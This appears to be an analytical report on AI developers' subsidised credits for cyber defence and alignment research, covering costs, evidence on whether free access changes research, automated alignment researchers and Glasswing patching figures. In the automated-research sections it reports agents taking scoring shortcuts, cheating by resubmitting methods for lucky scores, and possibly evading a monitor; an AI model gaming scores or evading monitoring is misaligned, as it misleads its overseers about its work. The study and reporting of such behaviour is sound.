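An alignment researcher with $1,000 in credits has the opposite problem. If the research credits covered Mythos Preview, $1,000 would buy 13 of the $75 reviews. Experiments on AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, cost more. In 2025, OpenAI published PaperBench, a test in which agents try to reproduce the results of machine learning papers. One 12-hour attempt with OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400 in API fees, and grading it with another model cost about $66. A $1,000 grant would have paid for two graded attempts, and the full test of 20 papers would have cost more than $9,000.

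A safety experiment usually needs many attempts under at least two conditions. To test whether an agent behaves differently when it believes it is being monitored, for example, a researcher might run fifty attempts with a monitor and fifty without. At PaperBench's price, these would cost $40,000, or 40 grants. An Anthropic fellow, who gets a $60,000 computing budget over four months, could run the experiment once and have $20,000 left for a follow-up.

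Prices per task have fallen since. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5. A saving of that size would reduce the experiment's cost to $24,000, or 24 grants. Researchers may not save that much, because newer agents can attempt longer tasks, and studying their behaviour on those tasks uses more tokens.

### What a dollar of credit costs the developer

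The best evidence on the cost of serving a model comes from Anthropic's IPO filing. In the first half of 2026, the company had $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If usage paid for with credits costs the same to serve as ordinary sales, the full $100 million in credits for Glasswing would cost Anthropic about $15 million.

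Serving was not always this profitable. In 2024, Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after server costs, was minus 94%, according to figures from The Information in The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025). The company spent about $1.94 to earn each dollar that year, compared with 88 cents in the first half of 2025. The 2024 figure comes from a press report and the others from the filing, so the definitions of cost may differ slightly, but the margin clearly improved.

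At these rates, $1,000 in research credits would have cost Anthropic about $1,940 to honour in 2024 and about $150 in the first half of 2026. The company could now offer each researcher about $13,000 in credits for what a $1,000 grant would have cost it in 2024.

Low serving costs also let a provider offer a discount without losing money on the service itself. OpenAI gives verified government bodies its Daybreak Blue tier at half price. If its costs were like Anthropic's, it would spend 15 cents to provide a dollar's worth of use at list price and collect 50 cents, leaving 35 cents. That is less than it might have earned from a customer willing to pay in full.

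OpenAI's costs may well be higher. Its adjusted operating margin was minus 109% in the third quarter, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. That figure can't be applied to credits either, because it covers the whole company, including the development of new models, and most of this spending would not rise if a water utility sent more requests. OpenAI has also cut prices aggressively, which leaves less room between price and cost, and it pays full wages for the training and support that come with the pledge.

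Fifteen cents may also be too low for Anthropic, because its cloud partners take a cut of sales made through them, and Glasswing members can reach Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. With partner fees and marketing included, the cost was 34 cents of each dollar. Credits need little marketing, and it isn't clear whether partners take a fee on them, so the figure for credits spent through a cloud service is probably between 15 and 34 cents.

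A stricter estimate of what the credits cost would include a share of the cost of making the model. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.70 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute of all kinds, including training and research, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). A dollar of sales therefore used 59 cents of compute. This figure is more suitable for judging whether Anthropic could afford to give away all its products forever than for estimating the cost of Glasswing, since Anthropic would have trained the model anyway.

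The estimate is highest when chips are scarce. Anthropic said in its filing that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Under those conditions, a token given to a defender may be one the company could have sold to someone else. The credit then costs close to its full face value in lost sales, although the chips still cost the same 15 cents. How often this happens depends on when defenders use the model, because an overnight search may use capacity that would otherwise be idle.

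### Low and high cases

Unused credits cost the developer almost nothing, and neither company appears to have published how many of their credits defenders have used. Some credits will also expire. OpenAI does not reinstate research credits left unused after a year, although researchers can apply for new ones.

The table gives a low and a high estimate for the two largest pledges. The low case assumes that defenders use 25% of the credits, though actual use could be lower, and that each dollar used costs the developer 15 cents. The high case assumes that defenders use all the credits and that each dollar of credit displaces a dollar of paid use. For sales, the table uses $25 billion for OpenAI, which is six months at its $50 billion run rate, and $28.5 billion for Anthropic, which is its actual revenue from April to September.

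| | OpenAI, $1 billion | Anthropic, $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low case: cost to the developer | $37.5 million | $3.75 million |
| Low case: share of six months' sales | 0.15% | 0.013% |
| High case: cost to the developer | $1 billion | $100 million |
| High case: share of six months' sales | 4% | 0.35% |

The high case is almost 27 times the low one, so the face value of a pledge is a poor guide to what the developer gives up. For OpenAI, the low case is also somewhat too low because it leaves out the wages of trainers and support staff. The company could narrow the range greatly by publishing the dollar value of the credits defenders have used and the amount it has spent on other help.

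Anthropic spends more on free access to Claude than on the Glasswing credits. Tom's Hardware estimated that free access cost the company at most $640 million in the first half of 2026. Even if Glasswing members used every credit, serving them would cost about $15 million, a little over 2% of that estimate. Free access also attracts paying subscribers, which gives the company a commercial reason to offer it. Still, the comparison suggests that cost was not the only reason Anthropic limited the credits to $100 million.

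### Cyber defence and alignment

OpenAI's $1 billion and Anthropic's pledges of $100 million and $35 million add up to $1.135 billion for cyber defence in 2026. Neither company has announced a comparable total for alignment research credits, but Anthropic caps each grant at $1,000 and receives thousands of applications a month. If it approved 1,000 a month at the full amount, it would give out $12 million in credits a year, about 0.015% of its October run rate. At 15 cents per dollar of credit, they would cost the company $1.8 million to provide.

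Counting only credits would understate what the companies give to outside alignment research. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. At the 2026 terms, four months of stipend and computing cost about $127,000 per fellow, so 200 would cost about $25 million, though earlier cohorts may have received less. OpenAI's 2023 grants with Eric Schmidt added $10 million. OpenAI also contributed £5.6 million to the British Alignment Project and offered up to $1 million in credits through the US government's research computing pilot. These add up to a little over $40 million in about three years. The pledges to cyber defenders in 2026 alone were more than 25 times as large.

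That ratio exaggerates the difference in real resources. Most of the alignment money is cash, or computing that fellows can spend as they choose, while most of the cyber money is credit that costs the giver less than its face value. In the low case for OpenAI's pledge, the company would spend less on it than the two companies have spent on outside alignment research since 2023.

Part of the gap is also reasonable. Cyber defence can use a huge number of tokens, because tens of thousands of organizations have software to check and a model can do much of the checking. Fewer people do alignment research, and credits are no use for some of their experiments. But this doesn't explain a cap of $1,000, which is too low even for the experiments that credits could pay for. If OpenAI set aside 1% of its $1 billion for alignment, the $10 million would give each of 167 researchers the computing budget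 of an Anthropic fellow.

The subsidies' share of all AI safety research is much harder to estimate. Outside the companies, the known sums are fairly small. The Alignment Project awarded £27 million in its first round. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. In early 2025 the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research and planned to spend about $40 million over five months, or $8 million a month. To meet its target for defenders, OpenAI would have to provide more than 20 times that much in subsidized use every month.

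The nonprofit that controls OpenAI could change these proportions. In March, the OpenAI Foundation promised to give away $1 billion in grants over the following year, according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026). That equals the face value of the Daybreak pledge, but a grant can pay salaries and rent. Not all of the money is meant for safety, since the foundation's aims include helping people whose jobs AI may eliminate.

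AI developers' own labs probably do most of the computing for safety research, and outsiders cannot see how much that is. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use combined in the first half of 2026, but the estimate does not separate safety research from building the next model. If 1% went to safety research, that would be $59 million in six months, more than the companies' support for outside alignment research over three years. The actual share could be much higher.

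### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's compute

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to superintelligence alignment over the following four years. This compute was for use inside the company, where staff could work with models that outside researchers could not access.

The promise was smaller than it sounded. "Secured to date" based the amount on the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so it would not grow as the company bought more chips. OpenAI also gave no schedule, so it could have kept its word by providing a quarter of the total each year or by providing nothing until the fourth year.

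By most accounts, the team received far less computing power than OpenAI had promised. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never fulfilled the promise and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. When Jan Leike resigned that month, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year into the four-year period. These accounts come largely from people who were unhappy with the company, but OpenAI has not published figures that contradict them.

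Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, so a company of that size that kept a promise to devote 20% of its compute to alignment would spend about $1.8 billion on it in six months. That is more than the face value of the access OpenAI has offered defenders, and many times what that access costs to provide, because the face value is calculated at list prices.

Credits are easier for their recipients to check than internal compute. A researcher with a $1,000 grant can see the balance in her account, while members of the Superalignment team had to ask OpenAI's leaders for chips that other teams also wanted. The public depends on OpenAI to report the total for its $1 billion pledge, but the company named an amount and a date, early March 2027, so people can ask how much defenders used by then.

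## Do free credits change what people work on?

Free access to an AI tool probably brings in some new users, leads others to use it much more, and shifts their time towards the work it makes easier. The best evidence comes from open-source programming and mouse genetics, because no AI developer appears to have compared researchers who received credits with similar researchers who did not. Newer experiments suggest that models can do some alignment research themselves, in which case credits can pay for labour as well as tests.

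### Who would have paid anyway?

Suppose a developer gives $1,000 in credits to each of 100 research projects, and 60 of the teams would have bought the same tokens with their own money. The developer can report 100 funded projects, but the subsidy's additionality is 40, because in the other 60 cases the credits crowd out private spending.

Some of the money saved may still do good. A team that saves $1,000 might pay a student for a few more days, or its university might spend the money on something unrelated to safety, but neither use would appear in the developer's records.

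Crowding out also accounts for most of the program's cost to the developer. Anthropic spends 15 cents to serve a dollar's worth of use, so serving the 40 extra projects costs $6,000. The other 60 projects cost $60,000 in lost sales. The total comes to $1,650 per extra project, of which $1,500 is lost sales.

The split between 60 and 40 depends on what was holding each team back. If all 100 teams are graduate students with a finished design and no budget, additionality is close to 100. If they all work in well-funded labs, it is close to zero. If they all need to read a model's activations, credits can't help with the projects they had in mind, though some may switch to behavioural tests, which credits do cover. The developer would then count new behavioural projects, but the field would have lost some interpretability projects.

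Counting projects also misses changes in their size. A team that would have paid for 500 prompts may run 5,000 when they are free, and get a useful result instead of a weak one.

Additionality also depends on how a program chooses recipients. A reviewer who picks the most polished proposals will tend to lower it by choosing teams that could have found money elsewhere. OpenAI's stated interest in applicants with little institutional support should raise it, though its preference for people affiliated with a research organization excludes some of those with the least support.

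### Free Copilot for open-source maintainers

*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) studies a subsidy that resembles AI credits. In June 2022, GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, opened its Copilot tool to the public for $10 a month. Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub gave it free to the maintainers of leading open-source projects, whom it chose using a secret internal ranking of projects.

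Because the ranking formula was secret, maintainers could not have manipulated it to qualify. Those whose projects only just qualified should therefore be much like those whose projects only just missed, so any jump in behaviour at the cut-off is probably an effect of the free offer. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Hoffmann and colleagues followed 187,489 developers for up to two years, but their main estimates use only the first year and only developers within 100 places of the cut-off. The comparison of who adopted the tool included 4,268 of these developers.

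| July 2022 to July 2023 | Just missed the cut-off | Effect of qualifying |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used Copilot | 10.0% | +6.1 points |
| Days of use | 2.1 | +6.9 |
| Coding, as a share of activity | 43.4% | +5.4 points |
| Project management, as a share of activity | 40.2% | −10.0 points |

The first two rows give a real example of the worked case. About 10 of every 16.1 eligible maintainers who used Copilot (62%) would have used it anyway, but about 76% of the days of use would not have happened without the offer. People who would otherwise have tried the tool briefly or used it now and then could keep using it for free. A developer that reports only how many people received credits would miss this difference.

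These shares are rough, because the margin of error on the 6.1 points means the additional share of users could be anywhere from about 14% to 51%. Some maintainers who missed the cut-off had other ways to get free access, such as a 60-day trial or a student account, so "anyway" doesn't always mean they would have paid.

About 84% of the eligible maintainers near the cut-off never used Copilot. GitHub did not tell them they qualified, and they found out only if they applied. A free offer that people have to discover for themselves reaches few of them, and those this one reached probably included many who were already interested.

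The other two rows concern how maintainers spent their time. Coding covers writing and submitting code, while project management includes handling reported problems and reviewing other people's contributions. Maintainers with free access shifted from project management towards coding, which matches the preference found in earlier surveys. They also worked with fewer people and tried more new projects and programming languages. The shift towards coding was larger among newer GitHub users, whose coding share rose by 11.2 points, compared with 2.5 points for longer-standing users.

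The fall in project management looks too large to come from Copilot alone. Only about 16% of eligible maintainers near the cut-off ever used it. Even if those users had started with the average share of project management and given it up completely, the average across all eligible maintainers would have fallen by about 6.5 points, less than the estimated 10. Maintainers of the same project share its rank, so one person's use may have saved work for colleagues who never used it. The two groups may also have differed in some way that the checks missed. Several other methods found an effect in the same direction, but its size is less certain. GitHub helped fund the research, and two of the five authors worked for GitHub and its owner, Microsoft.

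Hoffmann and colleagues explain the shift with a standard economic model, which also applies to research. A person divides a budget of effort B between core work, which costs p per unit, and other work, which costs 1. If the person values the two equally, the amount of other work is

m = B / (p^(1−σ) + 1)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one kind of work replaces the other. With B = 100 and p = 1, the person does 50 units of each. Suppose an AI tool halves the effort each unit of core work takes. If σ is 2, other work falls to 33 units. If σ is 0.5, other work rises to 59 units, because each kind of work is of little use without the other. The fall in project management implies that σ was above 1 for maintainers.

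Credits make behavioural tests cheaper but don't change the cost of interpretability. If researchers treat the two as substitutes, free credits will draw some of them away from studying models' internals. But credits could increase both kinds of work if surprising behavioural results make people want to look inside the model. We can't tell from the maintainers' choices which will happen, since alignment researchers may see their options differently.

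The Copilot evidence applies best to the open-source maintainers who now receive cyber credits, since they do the same job as the people studied. But the early version of Copilot completed snippets of code, whereas current models can work alone for hours, and a $10 subscription is a much smaller obstacle than a search costing thousands of dollars. The shift away from reviewing would matter if it happened again, because maintainers already struggle to check and fix the flaws that others report to them.

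Activity records can also miss what a tool does for its users. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) compared public activity before and after Copilot became free to everyone, among GitHub users who describe themselves as disabled. The size of any change did not differ significantly between disability groups, and the records could not show whether the tool made the same work less tiring. A count of papers by credit recipients would not show this either.

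### Cheaper access to engineered mice

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) is a more direct test of whether easier access widens the range of research. It examines agreements that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made in the late 1990s with the chemical company DuPont, which controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Before the agreements, academics who wanted to use such mice needed costly licences and had to report their progress to DuPont every year. Afterwards, they filled in a one-page form and paid a small fee.

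The agreements didn't change access to mice made by other methods, such as "knock-out" mice with a gene switched off, so these served as the comparison group. Researchers who use a mouse cite the paper that announced it, so Murray and colleagues tracked citations to more than 2,000 such papers, about a tenth of which described Cre-lox or Onco mice. They compared how citations to the two groups changed after the agreements, a method called difference-in-differences.

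Research on the newly accessible mice grew significantly, and most of the new citations came from researchers or institutions that had not cited that mouse before. The measure of variety was the number of keywords that no earlier paper citing the same mouse had used, which normally falls as a subject ages. *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (American Economic Association, 2016), which describes the published version of the paper, reports that this number kept falling for knock-out mice but rose for the newly accessible mice after the agreements. The supply of new Cre-lox and Onco mice did not seem to suffer, even though inventors had less to gain from restricting access.

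The kind of research that grew depended on which obstacle the agreement removed. Few academics had been able to get Cre-lox mice, and citations to them rose in basic research journals. Academics could already get Onco mice but needed further licences as their work moved towards applications, and citations to them rose in applied journals.

Murray and colleagues expected openness to matter most where researchers choose their own direction, and built on an earlier model to explain why. A scientist can follow either a practical plan, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative that she may find more interesting. She prefers the practical plan with probability α. A university lets her choose and pays a wage of w, so the work advances with probability αp. A company can insist on the practical plan but has to pay her an extra (1−α)z on average for the lost freedom. Here z is how much she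 dislikes working on the plan she did not choose. The company's approach is better only when p times the value of the next stage exceeds z. That value is lower at the start of a line of research, so freedom is worth most early on.

Much alignment research is still at an early stage, so under this model a funder gains by letting researchers choose their topics. OpenAI's general credit program gives them more choice than Anthropic's, which gives its credits to topics the company considers a high priority.

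The mouse study is encouraging for subsidized access, but the NIH agreements gave academics something closer to an open-weight model than to usage credits. A lab that had a mouse could breed it, alter it and keep using it, whereas a researcher with $1,000 in credits can't inspect the model's weights and may lose access when the credits expire. The agreements also covered every academic, while credit programs choose among applicants. Citations measure the volume and variety of research, which may differ from its value. The finding that newcomers did most of the new work carries over best. If the same holds for AI, credits will change research more when they go to people who have never studied frontier models than when they go to established alignment groups.

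### What Anthropic's fellows produced

The closest thing to outcome data for AI safety comes from Anthropic's fellowships. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows have published work from their fellowship. Some fellows developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, after seeing only a handful of attacks. Anthropic describes that work as a key part of the safeguards it later deployed.

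The 65% figure has no comparison group, so it can't show how much the fellowship added. Anthropic selects people who are good at carrying out research, and some would have published a safety paper without its help. Each fellowship costs about $127,000, which comes to about $195,000 per fellow who publishes. The cost per additional publishing fellow is about $363,000 if 30% would have published anyway, and about $847,000 if 50% would have.

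Anthropic accepts fellows from physics, mathematics and other fields who have no experience in machine learning, and they probably would not have written a safety paper without the fellowship. For a doctoral student already working on alignment, the fellowship may have changed only the topic and the co-authors. Anthropic could compare the two groups using data it already has.

When the program began, Anthropic aimed for every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author during a six-month fellowship. In a posting for applications due in January 2026, Anthropic reported that over 80% of previous fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received full-time offers. The later figures, over 65% published and over 35% hired, may be lower because Anthropic changed what it counts, because recent fellows have not finished writing, or because the program became less productive as it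 grew.

The fellowship influences what people work on, because Anthropic's researchers pitch the projects and fellows choose among them. The projects now extend beyond safety. USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school that advertised the program to its students, listed separate tracks for machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, safety, security and economic policy. Some work in the first two tracks could make models more capable without making them safer, so a publication count for the whole program would mix such work with safety research.

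Even a perfect evaluation of the fellowships would provide little evidence about the effect of credits alone, because fellows also get a salary, a mentor and four months of uninterrupted time. Many academics who receive $1,000 in credits already have a salary, but they don't get a mentor or uninterrupted time.

### What limits alignment research?

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. They expected the next limit to be designing evaluations in which a better score reflects a real improvement. This is the view of a few researchers at a company with a great deal of computing power, so it is weak evidence about what limits researchers at small universities.

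Outside researchers report obstacles besides cost. Some of those Bucknall and Trager interviewed chose topics to fit the access they could get, and more credits would not have changed that. The online ranking of obstacles put cost fourth out of five. But the Alignment Project in Britain drew more than 800 applications for 60 grants, so many people had a proposal ready and wanted money, though mostly money that could pay salaries.

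These accounts suggest that credits have the most effect on people who have a salary, the necessary skills and a research question about model behaviour but no budget for tokens, which is a fairly narrow group. Credits help researchers who are short of time only if a model can do part of their work.

### Can tokens replace researchers' hours?

Wen and colleagues tested this on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model is trained on a weaker model's imperfect judgments. It stands in for people supervising future systems smarter than themselves. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours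 in total, and closed 97%. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000 in tokens and model training, or $22 per agent-hour.

The result did not carry over well to production. When the researchers applied one of the agents' best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected they had not adapted the method well enough. The agents also took shortcuts. On a set of maths problems, one found that the most common answer was often right, which let it score well without using the weak model's judgments.

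In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) tried a broader set of problems. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, out of small open-weight models. Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each proposing a method, writing it up, training the model for about half an hour on one chip, and sharing the score with the rest.

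For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that improves from 60% to 80%, where 100% is the best possible score, closes half of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores, so a method that left any one test at its baseline earned zero overall. A separate check excluded methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. For each failure, one test was also hidden from the agents. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests, and the chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

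For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The conditions favored the agents, and the paper does not treat the result as a direct comparison. The human researchers proposed an idea once and never saw how it performed, while the agents received a score after every attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, compared with only about four human ideas per failure, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to overstate true performance. The paper adds that researchers at frontier companies might have done better with more time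 and stronger incentives.

Thirty runs that began with a researcher's proposal did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. In April, by contrast, Wen and colleagues found that giving each agent a different direction made the search faster and more successful. The August agents used a newer model and all read the same literature survey, either of which might explain the difference.

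The agents also tended to settle on one approach per problem. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% retrained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of their methods for reducing power-seeking used the same family of training techniques. Unlike the newcomers in mouse genetics, who widened the range of research, the agents narrowed theirs. When only methods that another model rated as novel were accepted, the agents did at least as well on the scored tests. In a separate simulated audit, though, the winning method did much better than the usual ones on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

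Chen and colleagues report that a monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder might be caught less often.

### What a research grant would buy

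If these results hold up, the standard $1,000 credit grant goes further than it seemed to. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour in API use, while they pay human researchers $150 an hour. The grant would therefore buy about 250 hours of agent time, or less than seven hours of a researcher's time. Five agents working for 48 hours would use about $960, so one grant would roughly pay for the agents in one complete run on one alignment failure.

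The team would still need chips to train the models, and API credits don't cover those. At the April study's rate of $22 an hour, which included training costs, the same run would cost about $5,300. An Anthropic fellow's computing budget would cover that several times over. Outside researchers already have most of what else they would need, because Chen and colleagues released their code and tests and mainly used open-weight models as targets.

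One part of the study needs access that outsiders lack. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on a simulated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit covered only the same ten failures, so a similar score doesn't mean the two models are equally safe. Anthropic sells the tokens such agents use, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that they can stand in for researchers.

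Cheap research labour would change the worked case at the start of this section. The 60 teams that would have bought tokens anyway were buying them to run tests. If models can also use those tokens to design and carry out experiments, the teams could use far more tokens than they would have paid for, so extra credits would produce extra work even among them. Price would limit what more people could do, and the $1,000 cap would hold back more research.

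Free credits would also change the mix of topics, because the agents work best on problems that already have a good automatic score. Chen and colleagues list what this leaves out: rare failures that nobody has written a test for, harm that appears only after further training, and damage to abilities their three general tests didn't measure. Wen and colleagues hope that handing over the well-defined problems will free people for vaguer and riskier ones. The Copilot maintainers did the reverse, spending more of their time on the work the tool made easier. In the economic model, the outcome depends on whether σ is above or below 1 for alignment researchers. It could well be below 1 for test design, since agents can't make progress without tests.

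### What the programs could publish

No program appears to have published what its rejected applicants did next, how recipients divided their use among topics, or how many research credits went unspent. This information would help show whether free credits change what people work on.

The fellowship figures lack a comparison group, which tracking the later work of rejected applicants would provide. The fairest comparison would be between applicants who narrowly qualified for credits and those who narrowly missed, as in the Copilot study. Anthropic receives thousands of credit applications a month, so it could also choose at random among proposals that its reviewers rate equally. That would remove most of the doubt about whether the two groups were alike.

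A breakdown by topic would show whether credits draw people towards behavioural tests, particularly if recipients also listed their previous work. Developers would have to be careful, since researchers may not want a company to publish what they are investigating about its models.

Data on unspent credits would help to show where price was not the obstacle. Someone who uses $80 of a $1,000 grant probably ran short of time, was blocked by a safeguard or found the model unsuitable. OpenAI must already know how much goes unspent, because its research credits expire after 12 months.

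The Alignment Project may be the easiest place to start testing this. In a few years, the British institute that runs it could compare the 60 projects it funded with the work of the 41 shortlisted applicants it turned down. Both groups had the same help with their proposals, so the comparison would come close to isolating the effect of the grant. With only 41 people in the rejected group, though, it could detect only a large effect.

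## Has subsidized access made software safer?

Some software is probably safer because of subsidized access. By 2 November 2026, open-source maintainers had patched 629 flaws found by Anthropic's models, as far as Anthropic knew, and companies in Project Glasswing had released thousands of patches for their own code. But nobody appears to have measured how many users installed these patches, or whether they made attacks less likely to succeed. Most of the patches came from large companies that could have paid for the model, so permission to use it probably mattered more than the credits.

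### From a finding to a safer user

One flaw Claude Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. The model built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, so a fake bank page would have looked real. A finding like this has to go through five steps.

1. The model reads the code and reports a suspected flaw.
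2. A person triages the finding and checks whether a fix already exists.
3. Someone reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who get time to act before the details become public.
4. The maintainers write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything else, and release it.
5. Everyone who uses the software installs the new version.

A patch protects only the devices that install it. wolfSSL's maintainers have released theirs, but devices still running the old version remain exposed, and may be more exposed than before, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, now assumes that attackers can turn a patch into a working exploit immediately, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

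Companies are often slow to install fixes. Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* describes a study, cited by IBM and Red Hat, which found that half the flaws in companies' third-party software components remained unfixed after 358 days. If companies fix a constant proportion of the remaining flaws each day, they will have fixed only about 16% after 90 days (1 − 0.5^(90/358)). IBM and Red Hat also estimated that a hypothetical flaw in a common Java tool might need attention in 285,000 applications, which would take 20 engineering hours per application, or 5.7 million hours in total.

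### The open-source figures of May 2026

On 22 May 2026, about six weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic published results from its own scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Count on 22 May 2026 | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | All severities |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | Part of the 23,019 |
| Checked by reviewers | 1,752 | Part of the 6,202 |
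| Real | 1,587 | Part of the 1,752, including flaws that reviewers rated less serious |
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | Part of the 1,587 |
| High or critical, reported to maintainers | 530 | Includes 175 that nobody had reviewed |
| Patched | 75 | Part of the 530 |

Six outside security firms did the reviews, except for a small number that Anthropic did itself. The reviewers found that 90.6% of the flaws they examined were real, but they agreed with the model's high or critical rating in only 62.4% of cases.

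The rows don't all share one base, so they don't show a single group shrinking from 23,019 to 75. The 530 include 175 unreviewed flaws, because some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send everything the model found. The other 355 had been reviewed. Adding the 827 confirmed high or critical flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported gives 1,182, more than the 1,094 in the table. The counts must therefore draw on somewhat different sets, perhaps because reviewers upgraded some flaws that the model had rated lower.

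The 75 patches are 14% of the serious flaws reported to maintainers, but only about 1% of the serious flaws the model claimed to have found. The 14% is the fairer measure of how maintainers responded, since they can't fix flaws they don't know about.

David Shipley, a critic of the figures who runs Beauceron Security, also mixed up two separate counts. He said that the headline number of 10,000 flaws, 6,000 of them critical, came down to about 1,500 that people had verified, according to an article reposted on longform.social. The 10,000 were high or critical flaws that Glasswing's partners had found, mostly in their own software. His other two figures (6,202 and 1,587 before rounding) came from Anthropic's separate scans of open-source code. He was right that reviewers had confirmed far fewer flaws than the headlines suggested.

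Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a vulnerability is made public. Anthropic had also missed some patches, because maintainers don't always announce them and it has to search for them with Claude. And the maintainers receiving the reports already had too much to do.

### What had changed by November

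Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its open-source findings. To test the first of those reasons, the table below compares the 2 November version with the 22 May version, whose text Openwall (2026), a security site, reproduced. Both count flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
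| Of these, without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day between the two dates, while maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the flaws already reported.

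Recent reports account for only part of the unpatched flaws. Even if all 629 patches went to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws (61%) would still have had no known patch in November, more than five months later. Many are probably minor, since the model had rated only 175 of the 1,129 unreviewed reports in May as high or critical, and maintainers may reasonably leave some of them unpatched. The 61% would also be lower if Anthropic missed some patches.

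Triage was slow too. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are still waiting because of limited capacity. The 6,009 include flaws that were already known and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because they affect code that rarely runs. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts both kinds as true positives, so the 94% success rate measures whether flaws exist more than whether they needed fixing.

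Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, examined the records behind the first dashboard in June. He noted in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the public list showed only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had announced 88 security advisories. Ten other flaws had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without being published. He calculated that at the early pace of reporting, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through the 23,019 findings.

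Some of his complaints no longer apply. The November dashboard lists more than 90 public vulnerability records, including one for the FreeBSD operating system that he had found missing. His worry about the backlog has held up better, because the models added almost 15,000 findings between May and November while Anthropic reported about 3,500. Some flaws have passed the deadline without a fix. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for overdue high and critical flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

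Independent evidence for these counts is limited. In *Project Glasswing: AI Discovery Outpaces Open Source Patching Capacity* (2026), the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance concluded that the main obstacle had moved from finding flaws to repairing them, but relied on Anthropic's figures. The six firms that check the findings work for Anthropic. The patches are the most reliable evidence, since maintainers decide for themselves whether a change is worth making.

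### What Glasswing's partners found

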